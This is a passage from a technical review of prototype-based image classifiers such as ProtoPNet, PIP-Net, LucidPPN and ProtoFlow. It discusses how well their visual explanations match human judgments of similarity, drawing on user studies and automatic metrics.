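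The maps are harder to read because they cover most of the bird and large parts of the background, so there is no longer a neat crop to show as the prototype. Wolf and colleagues accept this for the sake of accuracy.

For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, almost all of ProtoPNet's boxes were in the background of the image, while the Shapley maps included parts of the lungs. A doctor who trusted the boxes would have concluded that the network ignored the lungs. But the Shapley maps of the test image were similar for most prototypes, so they did little to explain how the prototypes differed.

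Methods that need less computation trace the score backward through the layers. Schlinge and colleagues chose one, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), because stretching relies only on the activation map. But PRP is not reliable for every backbone. In PixPNet's test with a shortened ResNet-50, the similarity score for PRP returned only after all the pixels had been restored, compared with 97.8% of them for the stretched map and 72.8% for the receptive-field map. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) offers a simple way to check any such map by blacking out its most important pixels and measuring how much of the similarity score remains.

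### Generating images from feature vectors

FeatInv shows what a feature grid contains by generating new pictures that would produce a similar grid. Neukirch and colleagues start with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and train an added network to steer it with the feature grid. Unlike the 2017 decoder, FeatInv produces sharp pictures of natural scenes.

To show what one component of the features represents, Neukirch and colleagues reduce it to a quarter of its strength and generate pictures from the original and altered feature grids with the same random noise. The pixels that differ show where the component matters. For photographs of indigo buntings, three components corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. The same procedure could work on the direction of a prototype, but they did not test it on prototype networks.

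The generated pictures only approximate the originals. With ConvNeXt, the classifier gave the generated picture the same label as the original in 76% of cases, and the typical cosine similarity between their patches was 0.61. With ResNet-50, the figures were 63% and 0.40. Some visible details must therefore come from the generator rather than the features. Each combination of model and layer needs its own generator, and training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics cards.

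Meinert and colleagues, one of whom helped develop FeatInv, point out that the method still draws on information from the whole image. A generated picture may help a reader understand what a feature vector contains, but it does not stop pixels outside the displayed region from affecting the score.

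## People's judgments of similarity compared with the model's

In most experiments, the researchers themselves judged whether a matched patch looked like its prototype, often from a few printed examples. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, were the first to run such tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people from outside the field. They conducted 19 studies with 50 participants each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On average, participants rated their experience of machine learning between having heard about it and knowing the basics.

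### Comparing ratings with scores

The study used a ProtoPNet that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained on the bird photographs. After pruning, it had 1,669 prototypes and an accuracy of 79.9%. Participants saw each prototype next to the region it matched and rated the pair from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores, heat maps and class weights, shuffled the pairs and replaced the species names with numbers, so that only the pictures could influence the ratings.

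ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06. Squaring this gives 0.0036, so the scores account for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings.

ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable from one photograph to the next, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares only the order. It was −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. Agreement between people and the network would produce a negative correlation here, because the calculation apparently uses each match's position in the network's order, from 1 for the closest to 10 for the most distant. If people's ratings fell steadily from the closest match to the most distant, the correlation would be −1. The published p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, fit this reading, because the usual test gives those values for ten data points, one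 per position.

Neither correlation was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between people's judgments of similarity and the models'. But with ten points, a correlation must be at least about 0.63 in size to be significant at the 5% level. ProtoPNet's −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that there were too few points to confirm. ProtoTree's result is therefore better evidence of a gap.

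The participants followed the reasoning suggested by the explanation, choosing the species whose prototypes looked most like the bird. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they rated ProtoPNet's prototypes 2.9 on average when they judged the class to be correct and 2.0 or 2.1 when they judged it to be wrong. When this reasoning led them to the wrong species, the likely reason is that the pictures looked either more alike or less alike to them than the scores implied.

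### Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

In one task, participants saw ten predictions, five correct and five incorrect, one at a time with their explanations, and said how confident they were that each was correct. With ProtoPNet, people accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people tended to believe a prediction once they had seen an explanation for it. Participants may also have accepted too many predictions because they expected the network's usual accuracy of about 80%, when it was wrong in half the examples. People still accepted the smallest share of incorrect predictions with ProtoPNet, compared with 57.6% with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions, and 67.2% with GradCAM, which draws a heat map for an ordinary network.

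In the other task, participants saw explanations for a network's four highest-scoring species and had to pick the correct one. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. People chose the right species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had used the same matches to classify the photographs, but it had also used the scores and weights.

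People did better with GradCAM, at 71.2%, but the comparison favors heat maps. Kim and colleagues scaled the four heat maps together, so participants could see which was strongest, but removed the equivalent information from ProtoPNet's explanations.

ProtoTree's full explanation was too complex for people to follow, so participants saw most of the path already filled in and judged only whether the last two prototypes were present. They reached the correct endpoint, out of four, 33.8% of the time. If the two judgments were independent and equally hard, participants got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They could follow a simple decision tree, scoring 86.5% on questions about one for fruit, but had difficulty deciding whether a part of the bird looked like the prototype.

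Participants still wanted explanations, though this doesn't show that the explanations helped them. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving. Participants also thought they understood the methods fairly well, but they lowered their ratings after seeing how they had done.

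### Choosing between pairs

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. It tested only two part-prototype models, on one dataset. Participants gave ratings on a fine scale, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what each step means. HIVE also relied on species labels, although most people can't tell 200 bird species apart. It showed participants the models' overly broad rectangles and hid the scores the models use.

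The objection to the ratings is serious for the correlations. If one person's "somewhat similar" is another's "somewhat not similar", the extra noise pulls a correlation toward zero, so the 0.06 may understate the real agreement. But hiding the scores was right for measuring agreement, because people who see a high score may find the pictures more alike.

Davoodi and colleagues instead asked people to choose between two examples. They trained six part-prototype models and one unsupervised method on the birds, the cars and a set of seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet, all with a ResNet-18 backbone. The models included Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype shift relative to each other, and SPARROW, which adds losses meant to make prototypes narrower and more distinct. The unsupervised method, ACE, cuts photographs into segments and groups them by their feature vectors,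 without classifying anything. The workers, also from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a test, and the researchers used hidden check questions to exclude careless workers. They marked the strongest part of each heat map with an outline instead of a rectangle.

The first experiment tested whether a prototype was clear by itself. Workers saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the one that better isolated an identifying part of the bird, car or animal. The second tested whether prototypes resembled the regions they matched. Workers saw two pairs, each with a prototype and its matching region in a new photograph, and picked the more similar pair. Davoodi and colleagues then repeated both experiments with the extra answers "both" and "none", because a method can win every comparison and still be poor.

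| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype accepted | Match preferred | Match accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3% | 95.2% | 71.9% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 63.6% | 89.6% | 51.9% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 47.4% | 61.1% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| SPARROW | 38.7% | 51.8% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0% | 60.3% | 46.1% | 35.0% |
| ACE | 37.6% | 53.3% | 22.6% | 30.6% |

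The "accepted" columns count how often workers chose an example, either alone or as part of "both". Every method did worse on matches than on prototypes. The difference is clearest for ProtoTree, where workers accepted 90% of the prototypes but only 35% of the matches. Clear prototypes are therefore weak evidence that people will find a method's explanations convincing.

The low acceptance rates may understate how many matches people find acceptable. A worker who found both pairs in a comparison acceptable might have picked only the better one, and the other would then count as rejected. Acceptance averages 36% over the seven methods, so the rates for the two pairs in a comparison add up to about 72%. Workers must therefore have answered "none" in at least 28% of comparisons. Depending on how they used "both", people would accept between 36% and 72% of the matches if they judged each one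 on its own. Even at 72%, more than a quarter of the matches would be unconvincing, although they came from the prototypes that mattered most to each prediction.

### Guessing the model's decision

In the last experiment, workers saw a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes and guessed which class the model had predicted. This time, each prototype came with its class number and its score as a percentage of the highest score. Workers guessed correctly 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet, 89.9% for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.4% for SPARROW and 48.8% for ProtoPool. Davoodi and colleagues left out ACE, which makes no decisions, and ProtoTree, whose tree did not fit the format.

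These results are far better than HIVE's, but the tasks are not equivalent. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12 and have the highest percentages, a worker can answer "class 12" without looking at the pictures. The instructions told workers to look at the class numbers. The experiment shows that people can follow the arithmetic of a prototype explanation, but it provides little evidence of whether they see the similarity.

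The study also used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Davoodi and colleagues tested whether ten were enough for the bird photographs by deleting all the other prototypes. Most of ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool reproduced only 39% of its decisions. Soria and colleagues' calculations show that ten prototypes are often too few to guarantee a bird prediction, but the ProtoPNet result shows that they are usually enough to produce the same label.

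ProtoPool's explanations were less complete and also harder to read. Several classes share each prototype, which makes the model smaller. But workers therefore saw three class numbers beside each picture, which made a single decision much harder to follow.

### How a prototype can win without looking similar

While preparing the experiments, Davoodi and colleagues noticed that some models classified well with only one prototype per class. On the seven groups of cats and dogs, a TesNet with seven prototypes in total was about 88% accurate, though its matches barely resembled the prototypes.

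This is possible because a prototype only has to be nearer than the prototypes of other classes. Suppose the best-matching patch of a fox photograph has a squared distance of 0.09 from the fox prototype and 0.16 from the wolf prototype. ProtoPNet's formula gives scores of 2.5 and 2.0, and the model predicts fox. If the squared distances are 9 and 16, the scores fall to 0.11 and 0.06, but the model still predicts fox, so its accuracy is the same. The explanation shows the fox prototype as the best match in both cases, although in the second the patch is not close to any prototype.

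If a class has only one prototype, that prototype also has to match every photograph of the class. A prototype showing a fox's face must still match a photograph of a fox from behind more closely than the wolf prototype does, and the best match may then be an ear or a patch of fur. If the class has ten prototypes, one may show a fox from behind. Using fewer prototypes makes a model quicker to inspect, but it can make individual matches less convincing. Davoodi and colleagues recommend judging the whole set of top prototypes for a decision, since the others may explain it better than the strongest one.

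### Scoring visual likeness automatically

Having people judge matches is slow, so many researchers use automatic measures instead. In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) use measures meant to approximate human vision. Their model, EMN, stores 2,000 randomly chosen whole training images as its prototypes. An encoder turns a new image into a vector, and over 24 rounds the model blends this vector with those of the stored images, giving more weight to those that fit best. It then predicts the class and shows the three stored images with the highest weights.

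*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* introduced LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures' features in a separate network. Another measure, DISTS, compares structure and texture. For both, lower values mean the pictures are more alike. Kim and Ha varied the number of prototypes on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

| Prototypes | Accuracy | LPIPS | DISTS |
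|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 96.63% | 0.575 | 0.339 |
| 500 | 96.63% | 0.559 | 0.330 |
| 2,000 | 96.69% | 0.540 | 0.322 |
| 5,000 | 96.69% | 0.534 | 0.318 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the displayed prototypes became more like the input, with most of the improvement coming before the collection reached 2,000 prototypes. A larger collection is more likely to contain a close lookalike, which is the same effect as in the fox example. Each explanation still shows three pictures, so the larger collection helps someone reading a single prediction, but someone checking the whole model has 25 times as many pictures to look at.

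It is hard to tell whether a person would notice a drop in LPIPS from 0.575 to 0.534. Researchers validated the measure on distorted and processed versions of the same scene, whereas EMN compares different photographs. LPIPS also compares features position by position, so two pictures of the same bird facing opposite ways can get a poor score. Because LPIPS is a distance in a neural network's feature space, it will give good scores to matches that people reject if that network and the classifier are both more sensitive to texture than people are.

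Another test avoids this problem by using labels. Kim and Ha trained the models on 20 broad classes, such as trees, each made up of five subclasses, such as oaks and pines, that were hidden from the models. They then checked how often the top prototype came from the same subclass as the input. It did 39.9% of the time for EMN, compared with 19.5% for ProtoPFormer, a model built on vision transformers, and 2.3% for ProtoPNet. Kim and Ha give chance as 1%, but a model that always found the right broad class and then picked an example from it at random would score 20%. ProtoPFormer did no better than that, and EMN did about twice as well. Even so, a shared label doesn't prove similarity, since two oaks can look quite different.

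A third measure estimates how much information the chosen prototypes carry about the input. EMN did best on four of the five datasets. ProtoVAE did best on the other, the handwritten digits, where its decoder works well.

The comparisons with older models need some caution. In Kim and Ha's test, ProtoPNet classified only 22.4% of the birds correctly, far fewer than the original networks did, and a network that has learned the species so badly is unlikely to find good matches. Kim and Ha acknowledge that human judgments would be the ideal test and that they used proxies because a study with people was not feasible.

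### Measures based on labeled parts and repeated runs

Schlinge and colleagues' software library, QuanProto, computes 22 measures, 13 of them new, for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The measures cover whether an explanation accounts for the prediction, whether it stays the same under small changes to the image, whether it differs between classes, how it relates to recognizable features, and how short it is. Most of these measures concern how prototypes behave across many images, whereas Kim and Ha measure how alike two pictures are.

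Two of the datasets allow tests that the bird images do not. Schlinge and colleagues divided photographs of ten kinds of animals by the colors of their surroundings, so that the training and test images had different backgrounds. This split can reveal a prototype that has learned grass instead of sheep. They also trained the models to recognize 49 visible attributes shared by several species, to test whether a prototype can represent a feature and not just a class. Taking all the measures together, PIP-Net was the most interpretable and robust of the three.

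Neither HIVE nor Davoodi and colleagues tested PIP-Net, so their results can't confirm that ranking. In the consistency scores that *OPAL* compiled for the birds, ProtoPool is ahead of ProtoPNet, which means that its prototypes match the same body part more reliably. But Davoodi and colleagues' workers accepted more of ProtoPNet's matches, 40.4% compared with 31.7%. This may be partly because their results include the cars, on which their ProtoPool was only 49.5% accurate. A prototype can also match the wing every time, and so score well on consistency, even if the wings look nothing like each other.

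Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they checked automatic measures of GradCAM's heat maps. On bird photographs that the network classified correctly, the strongest point fell on the bird in 92% of maps for the right species and 74% of maps for the network's second choice. A high value therefore shows mainly that the map highlights the bird. How well a map was located also had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

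### Studies with people in 2025 and 2026

The studies of EPIC and InfoDisent tested recent large models with people, using ImageNet photographs. Participants did only slightly better than chance at identifying the model's choice. But no published study appears to have repeated HIVE's comparison between a model's similarity scores and people's ratings on a prototype model of that size.

The closest recent work is *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026). Its model learns 1,024 prototypes on a frozen DINOv2 backbone without class labels. It assigns every location in an image to exactly one prototype and uses at most 16 prototypes per image. A linear classifier on its output scored 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% on the backbone's own features. Pardyl and colleagues report that DisParQ's concepts are more consistent across images than those of methods that rely on language, and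 that a user study supports this finding. A prototype can be consistent in this sense even if its scores do not match people's judgments of similarity.

In their study of ProDG, Borycki and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how similar a generated prototype was to the input, using three ImageNet photographs and three bird photographs. The question addresses similarity directly, but six photographs are a small sample of two datasets with 1,200 classes in total, and the rating scale has the weakness that Davoodi and colleagues criticized in HIVE. *PiPS* (2026), which explains how a model divides a scene into objects, collected 26 valid responses on the quality of its explanations.

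In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), participants first judged whether the patches belonging to one prototype were inconsistent. If they thought so, they sorted the patches into two concepts, and later judged whether the two resulting prototypes were more consistent than the original. This procedure reveals disagreements with the model that a single rating would hide, such as when one prototype responds to both beaks and feet.

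*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototypes outside image classification, on a program that drives a simulated racing car. Two groups of 25 people assessed the program, one group with prototypes of typical situations and the other with no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate how the program would fail but did not raise their overall confidence in it.

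## Changing the model so that its similarity is easier to see

People often see little resemblance between a prototype and its match, and a better display can't fix this if one prototype responds to several features. Several research groups have therefore changed how the network learns its prototypes, or what a prototype is.

### PIP-Net: two views, one prototype

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that one prototype can refer to different things in the real world. In the network, each channel of the backbone's output is a prototype. At every position in the patch grid, a softmax turns the channel values into shares that add up to 1, which pushes each patch toward a single prototype.

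During training, the network processes two altered views of the same image. An alignment loss, which Baniecki and Biecek write as follows, rewards it for giving both views of a patch the same prototype:

L = −Σ log(z′ᵢ · z″ᵢ)

Here z′ᵢ and z″ᵢ are the lists of shares at position i in the two views. Suppose there are three prototypes, and the first view gives a patch the shares (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the second view gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the product is 0.73 and the loss is 0.3. If the second view gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the loss is 2.0. If both views spread their shares evenly, they agree perfectly but the loss is still 1.1, so a low loss also requires each patch's shares to be concentrated on one prototype.

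The network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. To counteract this, a second term, the tanh loss, rewards the use of all prototypes. According to Schlinge and colleagues, the first training stage uses only these two losses and no class labels, and the second adds the classification error. PIP-Net has no projection step, and the reader instead sees the training patches with the highest shares.

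The alignment loss compares two views of the same photograph, which trains the network to ignore certain alterations. Because it never compares different birds, it doesn't directly reward the network for giving the heads of two sparrows the same prototype. That happens only if the backbone already gives the heads similar features or the other losses encourage it.

### What the purity scores measure

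The main evidence for PIP-Net is the purity of its prototypes. A prototype's purity is the share of its best-matching patches that show the same labeled object part. If nine of its ten best-matching patches include the bill, its purity is 0.9. Janusz and colleagues list scores for the bird photographs and add their own test, in which PIP-Net had a coarser patch grid and a largely frozen backbone.

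| Model | Patch grid | Backbone | Purity, training images | Purity, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 7 × 7 | Fine-tuned | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, original | 28 × 28 | Fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| PIP-Net, 2026 test | 7 × 7 | Only the final stage fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| ProtoQuant | 7 × 7 | Frozen | 0.47 | 0.47 |

PIP-Net's purity on training images fell from 0.92 to 0.35, which is below ProtoPNet's. We therefore can't attribute the original gap between the two models to the alignment loss alone.

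The grid may account for part of it. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a cell is 8 pixels wide in the fine grid and 32 in the coarse one, so the fine grid can place a match on an eye or a bill more exactly. This could raise purity without making the prototypes any more meaningful. (Even in the finer grid, a patch still depends on pixels outside its own cell.)

Fine-tuning may account for another part, because the alignment loss works mainly by changing the backbone and can do little when most of the backbone is frozen. The 2026 test is a reasonable comparison with ProtoQuant, which also has to work without full fine-tuning, but the test removes much of what makes PIP-Net work.

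Because Janusz and colleagues changed the grid and the fine-tuning together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. ProtoPNet reached only 0.44 with a fine-tuned backbone and a coarse grid, so fine-tuning alone is not enough, at least with ProtoPNet's losses. The most informative missing experiment is PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid and full fine-tuning. A fine grid without full fine-tuning would be harder to interpret, since PIP-Net's fine grid comes from changing the step size of some backbone layers, and the backbone needs fine-tuning to adjust to that change.

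Purity also depends on details of how it is measured. ProtoPShare has a purity score of 0.43, almost as high as ProtoPNet's, while ProtoPool's is only 0.35. But ProtoPool ranks above both in the consistency scores that *OPAL* compiled.

Even a purity of 1 would show only that a prototype always matches the head, not whether it responds to the head's color, outline or feathers. Elhadri and colleagues note that PIP-Net provides no description of what its prototypes mean, and *Personalized Interpretability* reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that don't correspond to a clear concept.

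### LucidPPN: separating color from shape

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, tested how much PIP-Net depends on color. They randomly rotated the hues of the bird photographs while keeping each pixel's brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, but the pictures in its explanations do not show this dependence on color.

LucidPPN has two branches. One receives the photograph in grayscale and uses a ConvNeXt backbone to convert it to a grid of 28 by 28 positions. The other receives the color photograph shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and processes each pixel separately, so it can respond to color but not to shape. Each branch outputs a map with values from 0 to 1 for every part of every class, such as the head of a cardinal.

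The network multiplies the two maps position by position and keeps the highest product for each part. A class's score is the average of these products over its parts. If a bird's head matches a cardinal's at 0.9 in shape and texture but only 0.2 in color, the product is 0.18. A head that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36. The explanation shows both factors, so a reader can see that the first head scored lower because of its color.

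To keep the parts in the same order for every class, training aligns the gray branch with part masks from another network, PDiscoNet, which learns from class labels alone to divide objects into parts. The explanation can then compare head with head and belly with belly. But as *OPAL* points out, this makes LucidPPN dependent on an external model. When Pach and colleagues left out the alignment, accuracy dropped considerably.

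| Dataset | PIP-Net | LucidPPN |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 84.3% | 81.5% |
| 196 car models | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| 120 dog breeds | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| 102 kinds of flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% |

The separation also makes it possible to measure what color contributes. Adding the color branch raised accuracy by 1.4 points on birds and 1.7 on flowers, but not on cars, where the same car model comes in many colors. But changing the hues lowered LucidPPN's accuracy on birds by 10.2 points, to 71.7%. The network multiplies the color and shape factors, so a wrong color can cancel a good match in shape.

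The gray branch alone scored 80.3% before and after the hue change, because a change that preserves brightness leaves the gray image the same. Color can still affect this branch despite the unchanged score. The gray value is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue, so pure yellow becomes 226 on a scale from 0 to 255 and pure blue becomes 29. A yellow bird and a blue bird still differ in the gray branch, where the explanation will attribute the difference to shape and texture.

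In a study with 60 people, half saw explanations from LucidPPN and half from PIP-Net. For each of ten photographs, they saw the model's two most probable species, without scores, and guessed which one the model had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net. The one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.044, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. LucidPPN also shows matching body parts for both species, which may have helped as much as showing color separately.

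Pach and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate shape from texture. This limitation is significant because, according to research they cite, neural networks tend to rely on texture and people on shape.

### ProtoConcepts: several pictures for one prototype

A less drastic change is to show more examples of each prototype. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which replaces each prototype's single point with a ball in feature space and illustrates the prototype with the training patches that fall inside the ball.

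For ProtoPNet, the new score is the old one with an upper limit:

score = min( log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) )

Here d² is the squared distance from the center of the ball, and r sets the ball's size. With r = 0.5 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 1.1. Patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 both score 1.1, but the original ProtoPNet would score them 2.4 and 1.3. A patch outside the ball, at a squared distance of 1, scores 0.7 in either network.

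The network therefore doesn't distinguish between the patches in a ball, which is a better reason to show them together than that they are the nearest ones. But the patches may still be far from each other, because two on opposite sides of the ball are twice as far apart as either is from the center.

Training penalizes large balls and pulls several prototypes of the right class toward each image. It needs no projection, but a ball that contains no training patch has nothing to show, so Ma and colleagues delete it. They varied the starting radius in a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes:

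| Starting radius | Prototypes left | Accuracy before deletion | Accuracy after deletion and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 61 | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 188 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 202 | 85.2% | 85.0% |

Small balls left most prototypes empty. Ma and colleagues warn that balls that are too large collect patches with different meanings. Detecting this requires looking at the pictures, because the accuracies don't show it.

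Several pictures can correct a wrong guess. ProtoPNet explained a male ruby-throated hummingbird with one patch that included the red throat. The patches from ProtoConcepts also showed gray heads and white breasts, and some had gray throats, so that prototype evidently covered more than the color red. (The two networks learned separately, so this doesn't reveal what ProtoPNet's patch meant.)

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk with the same kind of task as in the LucidPPN study. After removing one unusable response per survey, they had responses from 49 people for each model. Participants picked the model's choice 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which was not significantly better than guessing. ProtoConcepts' accuracy on the bird photographs stayed within about one point of that of the corresponding model without balls, and was sometimes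 slightly higher.

The reader still has to work out which features the pictures share, and there may be several. If all the patches show both a red crown and a long bill, adding more patches like them won't show which feature matters.

### Attaching descriptions

Describing examples in words could remove this ambiguity. *Semantic Prototypes* (Menis-Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos et al., 2024) uses such descriptions instead of a feature space. Each example's description, preferably written by experts, lists its objects and their attributes. The method searches for rules that fit examples of one class and no others. The prototype for a rule is the example that satisfies it with the least additional detail.

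The paper illustrates the need for such rules with a computer-rendered scene of five objects, which belongs to its class because it contains a small metal cube and a small sphere. Even with boxes around those two objects, a viewer couldn't tell whether their color, size, shape, material or position mattered. The rule specifies which of these properties matter. A scene with only those two objects would also be a better prototype than one that also contains three irrelevant cylinders. In a user survey, the method did better than widely used prototype methods at helping people understand.

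These prototypes describe labeled data. If the labels came from a neural network, the rules would describe which examples get which label, but the network might have used other criteria to assign them.

Suppose every training photograph of a woodpecker shows a red crown and a long bill, and a prototype responds only to the bill. The description "red crown" would fit all of the prototype's patches and correctly predict which training photographs score high, since the two features always occur together. But it would be wrong about what the network used. Testing which feature matters requires changing one without the other, for example by recoloring the crown, and checking whether the score changes.

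Other systems attach descriptions to learned prototypes. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (2024) presents part-prototypes with semantic concepts and sample images. *PRISM* instead uses natural language during training to shape the prototypes. This may make the prototypes match their descriptions better, but the same test applies, because a network can meet a training target by using any feature that occurs alongside the described one.

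*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) connects words and pictures more closely by decoding both from the same prototype vector. One decoder produces an image part and another produces concept labels, so a person can check whether a prototype labeled "red" also looks red. Agreement is useful evidence about the labels, but it may not explain why a new image part matches the prototype. A separate encoder maps new image parts to prototypes, and it could respond to something that neither decoder's output shows.

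### ProtoFlow: an exact picture of every point

The original decoder network could only approximate a prototype's image. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) uses a normalizing flow, a network in which every step can be reversed exactly. The model, ProtoFlow, can therefore turn a point in feature space into an image without projection or a separately trained decoder.

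A simple reversible step takes two pixels (a, b) and outputs (a, b + g(a)), where g can be any function, even a neural network. The output still contains a, so subtracting g(a) restores b. A flow stacks many reversible steps like this one, so it never gives two different images the same vector, as an ordinary backbone can.

However, they can place very different images close together in feature space. Let g(a) = 100a. The two-pixel images (1, 5) and (1.05, 0) become (1, 105) and (1.05, 105), which are only 0.05 apart even though the second pixels of the images differ by 5. The nearly identical images (1, 5) and (1.05, 5) become (1, 105) and (1.05, 110), which are about 5 apart. Distance in this feature space is therefore a poor guide to how similar two images are, even though each point corresponds to exactly one image.

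ProtoFlow gives each class several prototypes, each a bell-shaped probability distribution with a center and a spread. Suppose one class has a prototype centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has one centered at 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the classes are equally common, an image at 1.8 has a 58% probability of belonging to the second class, even though it is closer to the first center. A class that varies a lot can cover a wider region, which a single stored point can't represent.

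On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ProtoFlow scored 91.5%, compared with 84.9% for ProtoPNet. It scored only 59.8% on the 102 kinds of flowers and 53.6% on a set of cat and dog breeds. The available pretrained flows accept images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and Carmichael and colleagues also had trouble with overfitting on the flower and pet datasets.

One version of the CIFAR-10 model was trained with a loss that rewards the same prediction for two altered copies of an image, and another was trained without it. With the loss, the images at the centers of the prototypes looked good, but images sampled from the distributions were noise. Without it, the centers were blurry and uninformative, but the samples looked like members of their class.

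So a point can map back to a recognizable picture while the region around it maps back to noise. In the version with the loss, real images also lay farther from the centers. In general, almost no image lies near the center of such a distribution, so a reader who sees only the central picture sees an atypical point. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and with that many independent dimensions, a typical sample is about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from the center.

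When Carmichael and colleagues tested their heat maps by starting from random pixels, they also found that an image of pure noise was highly likely under the prototypes. The inverse is exact in all these cases, so it shows what a point stands for even when the result makes no sense to a person.

Many prototypes were also unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, removing 90% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. To explain parts of an image, ProtoFlow pastes one patch at a time into an average training image and measures how likely the result is. Carmichael and colleagues call this method approximate and post-hoc because the model depends on the whole image.

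### When a zero counts toward another class

Even a clear picture of a prototype doesn't show how the network uses it. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) extended Li and colleagues' decoder network to four prototype layers and trained it on handwritten digits. The network reached 98.05% accuracy. Prototypes in the first layer looked like digits, but those in the last two layers were almost indistinguishable blurs.

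The researchers then copied the deepest prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them and trained everything else. Accuracy was about the same, and it was also comparable when they used random vectors instead. The random prototypes decoded to sharp pictures too. Evidently the encoder can move the images to wherever the prototypes are, and the decoder learns to turn those locations into pictures. A sharp picture is therefore no evidence that training put the prototype in a meaningful location.

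In another experiment, the network only had to separate zeros from all other digits. A version with four frozen prototypes was 99.83% accurate. One of the prototypes decoded to a clear zero, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet the class weights linked that prototype to "others" with a probability of 66%.

The network can still classify zeros correctly because its class weights apply to distances, not to similarity scores. An image that matches the prototype exactly has a distance of 0, so this prototype adds nothing to either class total. For images farther away, a split of 66% to 34% moves the totals toward "zero" by log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66, per unit of squared distance. A digit that doesn't resemble a zero and has a squared distance of 3 therefore gets about 2 points of evidence for being a zero, which the other three prototypes have to outweigh for the network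 to classify it correctly.

García-Cuesta and colleagues warn that such a prototype can act as a decoy, and call for training constraints or audits that detect the contradiction. Some designs already have such a constraint. In LucidPPN and ProtoFlow, each prototype belongs to one class from the start, so a good match can't count directly toward another class. PIP-Net lets classes share prototypes but allows no negative weights, so a match can only add to a class's total.
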